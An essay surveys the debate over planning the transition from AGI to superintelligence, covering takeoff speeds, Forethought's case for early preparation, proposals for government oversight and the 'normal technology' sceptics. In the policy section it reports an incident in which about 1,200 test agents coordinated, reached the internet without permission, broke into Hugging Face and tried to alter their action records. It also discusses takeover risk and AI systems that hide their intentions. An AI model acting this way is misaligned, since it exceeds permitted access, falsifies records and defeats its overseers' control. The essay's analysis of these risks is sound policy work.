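# Can the transition from AGI to superintelligence be planned in advance?

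## AGI, superintelligence and the step between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all mental work. Several companies are trying to build AGI and expect superintelligence to follow. Planning for the step between them means deciding in advance who will act, what evidence they will act on, and how others will know they did.

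### Where authors draw the lines

The idea of such a step is more than sixty years old. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

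The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He quoted Good's passage and used a slightly looser standard, an intellect that greatly exceeds people in "virtually all domains of interest". According to the reference page *hyper intelligence* from the engineers' association IEEE, this breadth rules out systems that beat people only at a limited set of tasks. Even a very strong chess program would therefore not qualify.

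*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. It reserves the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper limits the experts to 2010 technology because, with unlimited tools, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them. Its bar for AGI is low, requiring only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is well short of a skilled professional. A system that matched experts on every task without surpassing them on any would fall between the two thresholds.

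So the step has no agreed length. A machine could outthink any individual, and so meet Good's definition, years before it could outdo an entire research field. Two people might agree on every event along the way and still disagree about when the transition began and whether it had finished.

It is already hard to say where the transition from AGI to superintelligence begins. Current models are superhuman at some things and weak at others, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, chose the term "proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not yet show human-level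 ability across the full range of real life. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the term "AGI" originated in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made AGI a contractual trigger. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, when Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had that role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This is the most useful detail from that launch for anyone writing a plan, because two companies with a great deal of money at stake had tied obligations to the term, and the arrangement did not last.

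### Four routes past human level

How would AI get from one level to the other? Genewein and colleagues describe four routes.

**Scaling** means more of what has worked so far: larger models, more data and more computing power, or compute. They measure it as effective compute, which also counts gains in how efficiently software uses the hardware. They estimate that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply effective compute roughly elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would bring a ten-billionfold increase. Scaling is the only route with a historical record to extrapolate from, but that record covers inputs such as compute. How much ability the extra compute would produce is much less certain, and good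 training data, money or energy could run short before then.

**New paradigms** would replace today's basic method, in which developers train a very large neural network on human-made data and then refine it. A new paradigm might learn from far less data or run on hardware modelled on neurons. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts almost impossible to predict and offer no forecast.

**Large groups of AI agents** could become superintelligent even if no single agent did. Companies and research institutes already solve problems that no individual could, and AI agents have advantages over human staff. A developer can copy an agent along with everything it has learned, start a thousand more within hours, and have them pool their experience directly. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. The unknowns are which problems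 can be divided up well enough for this to work, and how much of the gain would be lost to coordination.

**Recursive improvement** is the modern form of Good's argument: AI systems speed up AI research, which yields better systems, which speed it up further. Most obviously, AI systems could write better code and design better chips. They can also produce proofs, tools and worked solutions on which their successors train; DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from games against itself. Specialisation among agents may also contribute, if it frees resources to run more agents. The loop could accelerate sharply, but it could also stall, because experiments take time and hardware however capable the researcher is, and because it gets harder to judge whether a new system is better once there is no human work to compare it with.

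The routes can run in parallel and reinforce one another. In practice, a rule that applied only to very large training runs would cover scaling, but it could easily miss a company that trained nothing new and ran ten million copies of a model it already had.

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions that could slow these routes, and treat the weight of each as an open research question. Most are technical or economic, such as the supply of data or the tendency of research to get harder as a field matures. One is political. Governments or developers might deliberately slow down, for example after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between countries could override them. A forecast of the transition's speed therefore has to account for planning, since a plan that worked would change the speed it was designed for.

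Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind also think the arrival of human-level AI may bring "a series of transformative societal changes" rather than one great jump, as AI drives breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. Bostrom had already doubted that AI would stop at human level, comparing progress to a train that would probably "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. The DeepMind researchers agree, with low confidence. They think AI is more likely to stall before AGI, or to move fairly smoothly from AGI into a weak form of superintelligence, than to stop at human level, though they cannot rule out a much more abrupt change. If they are right that the changes will come in a series, a plan built around a single arrival day would cover only the first of many decisions.

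### Takeoff and the time it leaves

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, and its speed is how long that takes. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, define a fast takeoff as one that lasts months, weeks or days and a slow one as one that lasts years or decades. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's categories as minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's, so it is safer to state the duration than to use these labels.

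Expert estimates have long spanned this range. In surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014, respondents gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The samples were small, and the answers predate every system now in use. Bostrom expected a shorter gap than the respondents did.

A transition lasting decades gives governments time to use their ordinary methods. A legislature can pass a law, see it fail and amend it. States can negotiate a treaty and train inspectors to enforce it, and researchers can study each generation of systems before a more dangerous one exists. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this last advantage as the main argument for slow takeoff. It also warns that when capabilities grow gradually, developers may take each small step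 without reassessing the risks, whereas a single conspicuously dangerous project is easier to stop.

If the transition takes only months, there will be little time to work out a response during it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought expects that by default there will be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". Legal powers, trained staff, tests that the parties have accepted, and someone with the authority to order a stop would have to be in place beforehand. A new statute or treaty would probably arrive after the transition was over.

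If takeoff lasts only days, even the person with authority may respond too slowly. Bostrom gives an example from finance. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs sent American share prices into a downward spiral that briefly erased about a trillion dollars. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic circuit breaker halted trading in one heavily sold futures contract. Trading resumed five seconds later and prices steadied. The breaker worked because its designers had foreseen that trouble might come too quickly for people to respond, and had decided the response in advance.

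The exchange's trading halt is an encouraging case, but an easy one, because prices are exact and public and the exchange would lose little by stopping its own market. An AI developer would be judging something much harder to measure, often where outsiders couldn't see it, and pausing might let a rival take the lead.

### Five things that people call a plan

The word "plan" covers at least five different things in this debate, and they do different jobs.

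A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen and when, ideally with a probability attached. A *scenario* is a detailed story of how events could unfold, which may be instructive even if its author thinks it unlikely. A *list of preparations* describes work to do now, such as training inspectors or drafting emergency powers. A *conditional commitment* is a promise of the form "if X happens, we will do Y." For example, a company might promise to stop training if a model passes a certain test. An *enforceable agreement* binds two or more parties and imposes consequences for breaking it.

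A usable plan for action needs a trigger, an actor, an action and a means of checking. The five kinds need these to different degrees.

| Kind of plan | Trigger | Actor | Action | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | None; it needs a date and a measurable quantity | None | None | Comparison with what happened |
| Scenario | Early signs that this story is the one unfolding | Characters in the story, none of them bound | Illustrative only | Regular monitoring for those signs |
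| List of preparations | None; it needs a deadline | Someone responsible for each item | Specific work that starts now | Whether the work is done on time |
| Conditional commitment | An event that people can measure | The party making the promise | A stated step | Evidence open to outsiders |
| Enforceable agreement | An event that all parties define the same way | Every party, and someone to enforce the terms | A stated step, and a penalty for breach | Inspection that does not depend on trust |

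Much confusion comes from mistaking one kind of planning for another. People may take a detailed scenario for a plan, though it obliges nobody to act, or a company's promise about its own models for an agreement, though the company can withdraw it.

The trigger is often the hardest part of a plan to write. "When superintelligence arrives" would not work because its arrival could be hard to detect. In discussing their own definition, Genewein and colleagues note that no existing benchmark measures general ability beyond the human level, and that a direct test against thousands of experts over several years would be completely impractical. They add that people might fail to recognise a superintelligence they were using, particularly if they gave it only mundane tasks. A workable trigger has to be narrower and come earlier, such as a measured rise in how much of a developer's research AI systems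 carry out.

Forecasts and scenarios help with planning even though they don't commit anyone to act. Genewein and colleagues recommend maintaining many of both, updating them as measurements come in, and identifying in advance the thresholds that would show which future is unfolding. Others can then commit to specific actions if a threshold is reached.

### The main positions

People who work on this question disagree about how quickly AGI will lead to superintelligence and about whom to trust to keep their promises once doing so goes against their interests.

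Those who want to prepare now argue that a fast transition will force institutions to make lasting decisions without time to think, so they need to do that thinking beforehand. Sceptics of detailed plans reply that nobody can foresee the systems or the circumstances well enough, and that the ability to adapt matters more. Some of these sceptics expect AI to be a "normal technology" whose effects arrive slowly enough for societies to adjust. Some developers propose that companies agree on limits to capability, or on waiting periods before exceeding a given level. Others expect to hand much of the safety research to AI systems, which would then have to meet something like Good's condition of docility. Advocates of a verified slowdown want development to proceed at an agreed pace, with each side able to check on the others. Those who favour a halt argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence,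 and that the only safe plan is to stop before building one.

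## The case for preparing before the systems exist

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse make the fullest argument for early preparation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought. The number of people doing research grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows many times faster. They argue that once AI can do most of the thinking that researchers do, technology will advance faster than any government has had to handle, and decisions that would have been spread over a century will arrive within a few years. Some of those decisions will be hard to reverse. They conclude that institutions will not be able to learn from their mistakes quickly enough, so some of the preparation has to happen before AI reaches that point.

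### A century in ten years

To show what that pace would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse replay the last hundred years at ten times the speed, starting in 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

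Human thought, conversation and learning don't speed up along with everything else, and neither do many official timetables. If they did, the same events would just happen sooner. In a second thought experiment, which illustrates this better, technology advances between 1925 and 2025 exactly as it did, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People have just as many inventions to deal with but less time to understand each one.

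Small procedural delays matter more in such a world. In 2020, America's drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. Forethought points out that one possible reason was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a month's delay would be equivalent to ten months now, and a four-year term of office would see as much technological change as forty years do at today's pace.

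Research would speed up unevenly. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology can advance a long way through reasoning and simulation, but particle physics needs enormous machines, and drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Governments would therefore face some new technologies long before others that might have helped to manage them. Trial and error would also lose much of its value, since it works only if the problem is still much the same by the time people have learned from their mistakes.

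### Where the speed would come from

The growth estimate rests on two trends as they stood in early 2025. The cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. The hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run about 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year. That is 2,400% annual growth, compared with 4% for human researchers, so MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that AI research effort is growing about 600 times faster.

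They then ask how much extra effort a century of progress in a decade would take. Their model comes from growth economics and includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. And when more people work at the same time, they duplicate more of one another's work. With both effects in the model, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year.

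The authors expect AI research effort to match that of all human researchers within two decades, and possibly well within one. They give two scenarios for the ten years after AI reaches that level.

| Growth over the ten years after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest models | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
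| Compute for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative case far exceeds the 600-fold threshold, and by the authors' model it would bring more than three hundred years' worth of progress. (They later call it a ten-billion-fold increase, but their yearly rates multiply to ten million.) The conservative case assumes no recursive improvement. The aggressive case includes a loop in which AI keeps improving AI software, and the authors give such a loop roughly even odds of producing accelerating progress.

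Research needs laboratories and materials as well as thought, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that progress across fields can average a century's worth even if some fields stand still. They add that AI could get much more out of existing data, and that with so much thinking available, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best experiments. To allow for physical limits, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which the conservative case still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

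An error in any one growth rate would probably not overturn the argument, even though some of the rates are very uncertain. The 90% range for recent growth in training compute runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The allowance for physical limits is less secure because it is an assumption that nobody has measured. If a field needs more laboratories to test more ideas, a millionfold increase in ideas won't help much until someone builds the laboratories. The forecast is best supported for work that happens mostly inside computers. It is that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that AI comes to substitute for human researchers and that nobody agrees to slow down.

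### What would arrive in that decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled could change how well the whole future goes. AI systems might escape human control. New weapons might include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals. A small group could concentrate power in its own hands, or a regime could fix its values permanently. Societies would have to decide what they owe to digital minds that may be conscious, and who may claim resources in space. Competition could reward whichever country took the most risks, and AI could either corrupt public reasoning or greatly improve it. Their list also includes sharing the new wealth, and challenges that nobody has thought of yet.

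People could use AI to seize power. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or change sides. An automated army and civil service that obeyed one person would end that dependence. The plotters might already hold office, or they might work for a company that builds the systems and hide instructions in them. A foreign state could also break into the systems.

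Plotters could seize power before superintelligence exists, because they start with some power of their own and need only AI systems that can do the work of people who might otherwise refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI systems acting for themselves. The people who had seized power would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the old constitution.

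Preparing for a coup of this kind means settling some awkward questions early. For example, a model may have instructions both to respect the US Constitution and to obey the President. Someone has to decide how sure the model must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Developers can write the answer into a model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. Governments can also spread data centres and chip production across several democracies, so that no single group controls them all. The likelihood of a coup depends partly on choices that legislatures have yet to make. A legislature that refused to fund an army without human soldiers would block the most direct route, although it might then worry about rivals who had built such an army.

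Agreements to share power are best made well before anyone needs them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if the United States and China were racing to build superintelligence, and the winner could dominate the loser, the two could promise in advance that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a one-in-five chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and wealth to a 20% chance of all of it. The two are worth the same on average, but the guarantee is better because a fifth of a vastly larger economy already buys security, health and comfort, and the other four-fifths add less.

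The room for a deal depends on how confident each side is of winning. Suppose a country values any share of the total at the square root of that share, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. If it puts its chance of winning the whole at p, the race is worth p to it, and it will accept any guaranteed share above p². When both sides put their chances at 50%, each will accept anything over 25%, which leaves half the total to bargain over. If both are overconfident and put their chances at 70%, each needs 49%, which leaves only 2%. At 75%, each needs about 56%, so no deal is possible.

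The calculation also shows why the chance to reach an agreement disappears. As one side pulls ahead, its p rises and it demands harsher terms. Once it has won, p is 1 and it has no reason to concede anything. The same applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take full control of the government, but that agreement will weaken as it becomes clearer who would be in the group.

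The calculation leaves out enforcement. A promise to share is worth little if the winner can break it without penalty, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making it credible would be very hard. They suggest AI might help, for example through automated systems that both sides trust to enforce a treaty. Those systems may not be ready until the race is nearly over, when the leader has the least reason to accept them. An early agreement would therefore have to rely at first on older methods, such as inspections and the threat of retaliation.

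### Why not leave the rest to superintelligence?

Some people who expect superintelligence think we should work now on alignment, which means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and leave other preparation until later. They argue that a misaligned system will take over, making any other preparation useless, and that an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than anyone could today.

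MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, paying more chemists to search for drug candidates by hand has limited value. They would also mostly put off work on nanotechnology and on technologies for reshaping people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late, when much better help is available.

Under their test, a problem should not wait if it will arrive before superintelligence can help with it, as a coup might, or if some way of solving it will have disappeared by then, as with the agreement to share power. Early work is also worthwhile if it would make superintelligent help arrive sooner, or change who can use that help and what kind of advice it gives.

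Many opportunities close because people and institutions are slow. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed up the negotiators. Precedents can also last for decades. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and states may agree on new rules around 2027. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so whoever is in charge when a short transition begins will probably still be there when it ends. AI researchers also have leverage now, because they can refuse to work for a company that crosses agreed red lines, but they will lose most of this leverage once AI can do their jobs.

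Making good use of AI advice also takes preparation. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. An excellent AI adviser is of little use to a minister whose department has not approved it, or who has never learned when to trust it. Developers also have to decide whether an AI adviser should flatter its users or challenge them, and the choices they make now may carry over to much more capable systems.

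Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a more basic criticism when Forethought posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the plan assumes people can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. He put the chance of an AI takeover at around 90% and objected that the paper never mentions a pause or a moratorium. He thought that preventing superintelligence from being built was the only practical solution and that it would also remove most of the other challenges.

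Moorhouse replied that a risk capable of ruining everything does not automatically deserve all the effort. Other preparations matter only if humans stay in control. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% gives humans a 40% chance of staying in control, while someone who puts it at 1% gives them a 99% chance. The pessimist should therefore value the other preparations about 40% as highly as the optimist does, which is still far from zero. At Colbourn's estimate of 90%, the figure falls to about a tenth. Colbourn answered that even this was too generous, because the only way to avoid a takeover is to stop building the systems, which would make the other preparations redundant.

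Much of this dispute depends on how likely a takeover is, which arguments about institutions can't settle. The authors' side did make concessions on two of Colbourn's narrower points. He warned that by the time anyone confirms that a dangerous threshold has been crossed, it may be too late to carry out the promised response. They agreed that simple "if-then" policies could fail in this way against a system that hid its intentions, and said the paper should perhaps have stressed pausing as an option.

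Colbourn also objected to the paper's proposal to bring the intelligence explosion forward so that it would be more gradual. The proposal's reasoning is that if developers use up the available software improvements earlier, fewer will remain to drive a sudden jump. Colbourn called this reckless, because nobody knows at what point self-improvement would take hold. Forethought's side accepted that the proposal would be reckless if it accidentally set off an explosion sooner, and concluded that developers should measure and report much more about how far AI is automating its own development.

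### Three priorities for governments

Better measurement is also the first demand in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), so the paper does not commit their employers to anything. Even so, senior people at companies trying to automate AI research asked governments for ways to constrain it.

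Chan and colleagues consider a narrower scenario than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. They worry that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less through better software alone. They call the evidence preliminary and the outcome uncertain, but argue that progress at that speed would be too fast for normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

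Visibility comes first because companies use their most capable systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and existing reporting rules do not properly cover that use. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much of a company's research is done by AI systems and how quickly its algorithms are improving. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need that breakdown to estimate whether automated research would accelerate or fade. Tom Davidson, a co-author, has since made a similar request for company data in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026).

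Reports alone may not be enough, so the authors also suggest independent evaluation before a company puts a new system to work internally, and auditors stationed inside some companies. They compare this with how American agencies supervise nuclear plants and banks. Incident reporting would fill another gap. According to Olson (2026) in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, the news site Axios revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, but a regulator should not have to learn of them from journalists.

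Companies have already chosen to publish some figures. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. MacAskill and Moorhouse had proposed that everyone agree in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's figure measures something different, but a trigger of that kind is now close enough that somebody ought to decide how to measure it.

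**Steering and constraint** covers what governments would do with the information. They could make safety measures a condition of further development, or limit how far capabilities may increase within a given period, which GovAI's summary of the paper calls a "speed limit". They could work with data-centre operators and AI companies to prepare ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down a whole site. They could also fund tools for checking that companies and countries keep to any agreed pace, since no one will want to slow down if a rival doesn't.

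Another proposal is to run certain tests of automated research systems on networks with no connection to the outside world. An incident at OpenAI shows why. The company gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

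Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider steering research towards safety and neglected diseases, through tax incentives, prizes or grants of computing time. Countries could share incident reports, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and make clear in advance how they would respond if another state began one. Making those responses clear matters because a modest lead might become decisive, and a state that feared this might strike first. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

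**Adaptation** means preparing the rest of society. Governments would keep emergency plans for a collapse in employment, an international crisis or a loss of control over AI, and would learn to use AI safely in their own work. To protect checks on power, they could require government AI systems to follow the law and could publish the specifications that govern those systems. They could also give citizens and civil society AI tools good enough for detecting and contesting abuses.

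Biology shows why some preparation has to start early. AI might speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine against it by the same amount, but the virus then spreads by copying itself, while the vaccine still needs factories, deliveries and someone to give each injection. Legal and institutional protections have similar delays. According to Chan and colleagues, these safeguards can take years to establish, so work that began only once the dangerous capability existed would finish too late.

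This reasoning is convincing, but it supports a firmer programme than the paper proposes. Most of the proposed measures are things that policymakers should "consider", with no deadline or responsible agency. The paper leaves the thresholds for stricter oversight open and acknowledges that nobody has yet precisely defined the onset of an intelligence explosion. A government could agree with every recommendation and still have nothing ready in 2028, when, on some extrapolations the paper cites, AI could be completing research projects that take people months.

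### If the transition turns out to be slower

Some commentators doubt that an intelligence explosion should be the focus of the debate. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether rapid self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about speed and scale. This distinction helps in deciding what to prepare, because some measures are useful as long as the claims about direction are right.

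MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much early preparation has little downside if an intelligence explosion never comes, and that seems right for several measures. Stockpiles of medical countermeasures are useful against natural epidemics as well as engineered ones. Officials who can use AI competently will be better at their jobs whether change takes two years or thirty. Incident reports are worth having for existing AI systems, as are rules that make government AI obey the law. Reporting on AI research would also help to show whether the forecasters or the sceptics are correct.

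Rules for space resources and agreements to share power become urgent if a century of change happens in about a decade. Forethought estimates that this could happen even without a software explosion. If progress stays near its historical pace, states can take up most of these questions later, with better information, though they would still have to watch for early precedents.

A speed limit on capabilities, ready-made options to halt research jobs and declared policies on deterrence are mainly useful if the transition lasts months. In a slower one, legislatures could design such measures after seeing the systems they are meant to control. Having them ready early is also risky, because a standing power to stop research can be abused for as long as it exists. Verification tools are a better early investment, since they take time to develop and a government can pay for them now without deciding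 whether to use them.

Laws about digital minds call for the most patience. MacAskill and Moorhouse want society to start on the subject now, but they think the most important work at present is to research which rights would be desirable and under what conditions. Some rights could protect conscious systems from serious harm, while others could make it easier for AI to take power. A legislature that chose between them today would be guessing, and the resulting law could stay in force for sixty years, as the space treaty has.

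## The case against detailed plans

Even MacAskill and Moorhouse would research the rights of digital minds before legislating on them. Sceptics want similar restraint in most planning for superintelligence, for reasons that people often conflate. Some think a fast takeoff is unlikely. Others say nobody can foresee one in enough detail to plan for it. Still others warn that plans made now could do harm by concentrating power, entrenching mistakes in law or intensifying a race.

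These claims need different evidence, and someone can hold one without the others. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who writes on AI policy, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very probably arrive within twenty years, but he opposes writing detailed standards for it now.

### Why the effects might come slowly

The best-known sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have enormous effects. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species, exempt from the limits on how fast societies absorb new technology.

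They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products, persuading people to use those products and reorganising workplaces around them. Electric dynamos were common for decades before they had a visible effect on productivity statistics, which came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from them until they redesigned their buildings and production lines. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

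Safety adds further delay. A sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing its inputs partly revealed the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Self-driving cars improved through a loop of practice and correction much like AlphaZero's, but they took more than two decades where AlphaZero took hours, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game.

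Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained through their tools. They would therefore compare AI alone with people using AI, and they expect AI alone to do much better on few real-world tasks. If they are right, keeping control of AI mostly requires familiar engineering, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs.

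The argument about diffusion is convincing for hospitals and factories, but less so for AI companies, where a takeoff would begin. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for customers to adopt it. The steep rise in the share of Anthropic's research that is automated shows how quickly that can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use in the wider world, so faster progress inside laboratories matters less than it seems. They also expect bottlenecks to slow the research itself.

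### What nobody can foresee

Ball accepts that the research is speeding up. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), he wrote that America's leading AI companies had already begun automating large parts of their work. He expected this to happen almost entirely out of public view, with no single event to mark it. He could not say how much difference it would make. Among the possibilities he sketched, automated researchers might raise the yearly gains in software efficiency by a fifth or multiply them by ten.

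A week later, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), Ball discussed what governments should do. In his cautious case, noticeably better models would appear every month or two instead of every three or four months. In his most bullish case, superintelligence would arrive between a few months and a couple of years after automated research began in earnest. He considered both possible and told policymakers that this uncertainty was the most important fact they had.

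For AI catastrophes, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the common practice of multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and comparing the result with the cost of prevention. An insurer can price a car policy from the records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of past cases nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

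Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of losing 100 units of value, an expected loss of 10. A preparation that takes 0.3 units to carry out cuts that chance by a twentieth, to 9.5%, which reduces the expected loss by 0.5. The net gain is 0.2, so if the preparation also has side effects with an expected harm above 0.2, it does more harm than good.

The answer changes with the probability:

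| Chance of the loss | Average saving | Gain after the cost of 0.3 | Gain after side effects of 0.2 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| 6% | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Serious people hold views across this range and beyond it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should refuse the preparation, while someone who puts it at 30% should want it even with the side effects. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to do nothing, but it does favour measures that take little to implement. If the same protection took 0.03 to implement and had no side effects, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.6%.

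Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position without the arithmetic. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favor resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

Most of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and building early-warning systems. Others, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, would be useful if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously for now, and they want governments to be readier to change course if AI's trajectory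 changes. A government following that advice would need a conditional plan, because it would have to decide beforehand what evidence should make it change course.

### How a plan could do damage

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about **concentrating power**. A government that feared superintelligence might want only a few closely watched companies to have powerful AI. Those companies would face less competition, and a flaw in one widely used model could expose everything built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread through many computers in the 2000s.

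Such restrictions would also tend to grow. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that controls on nuclear weapons rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and a determined state can catch up with the leading models within months. To enforce restrictions, a government would have to control openly released models and even paid access to capable ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. As a warning, they cite America's attempt to keep strong encryption from criminals, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government eventually backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

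This is a good argument for setting limits on emergency powers. The alternative, resilience, has a weakness too. It requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and many schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this weakness and describe the American federal government as poor at this kind of work. When they wrote in May 2026, it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits.

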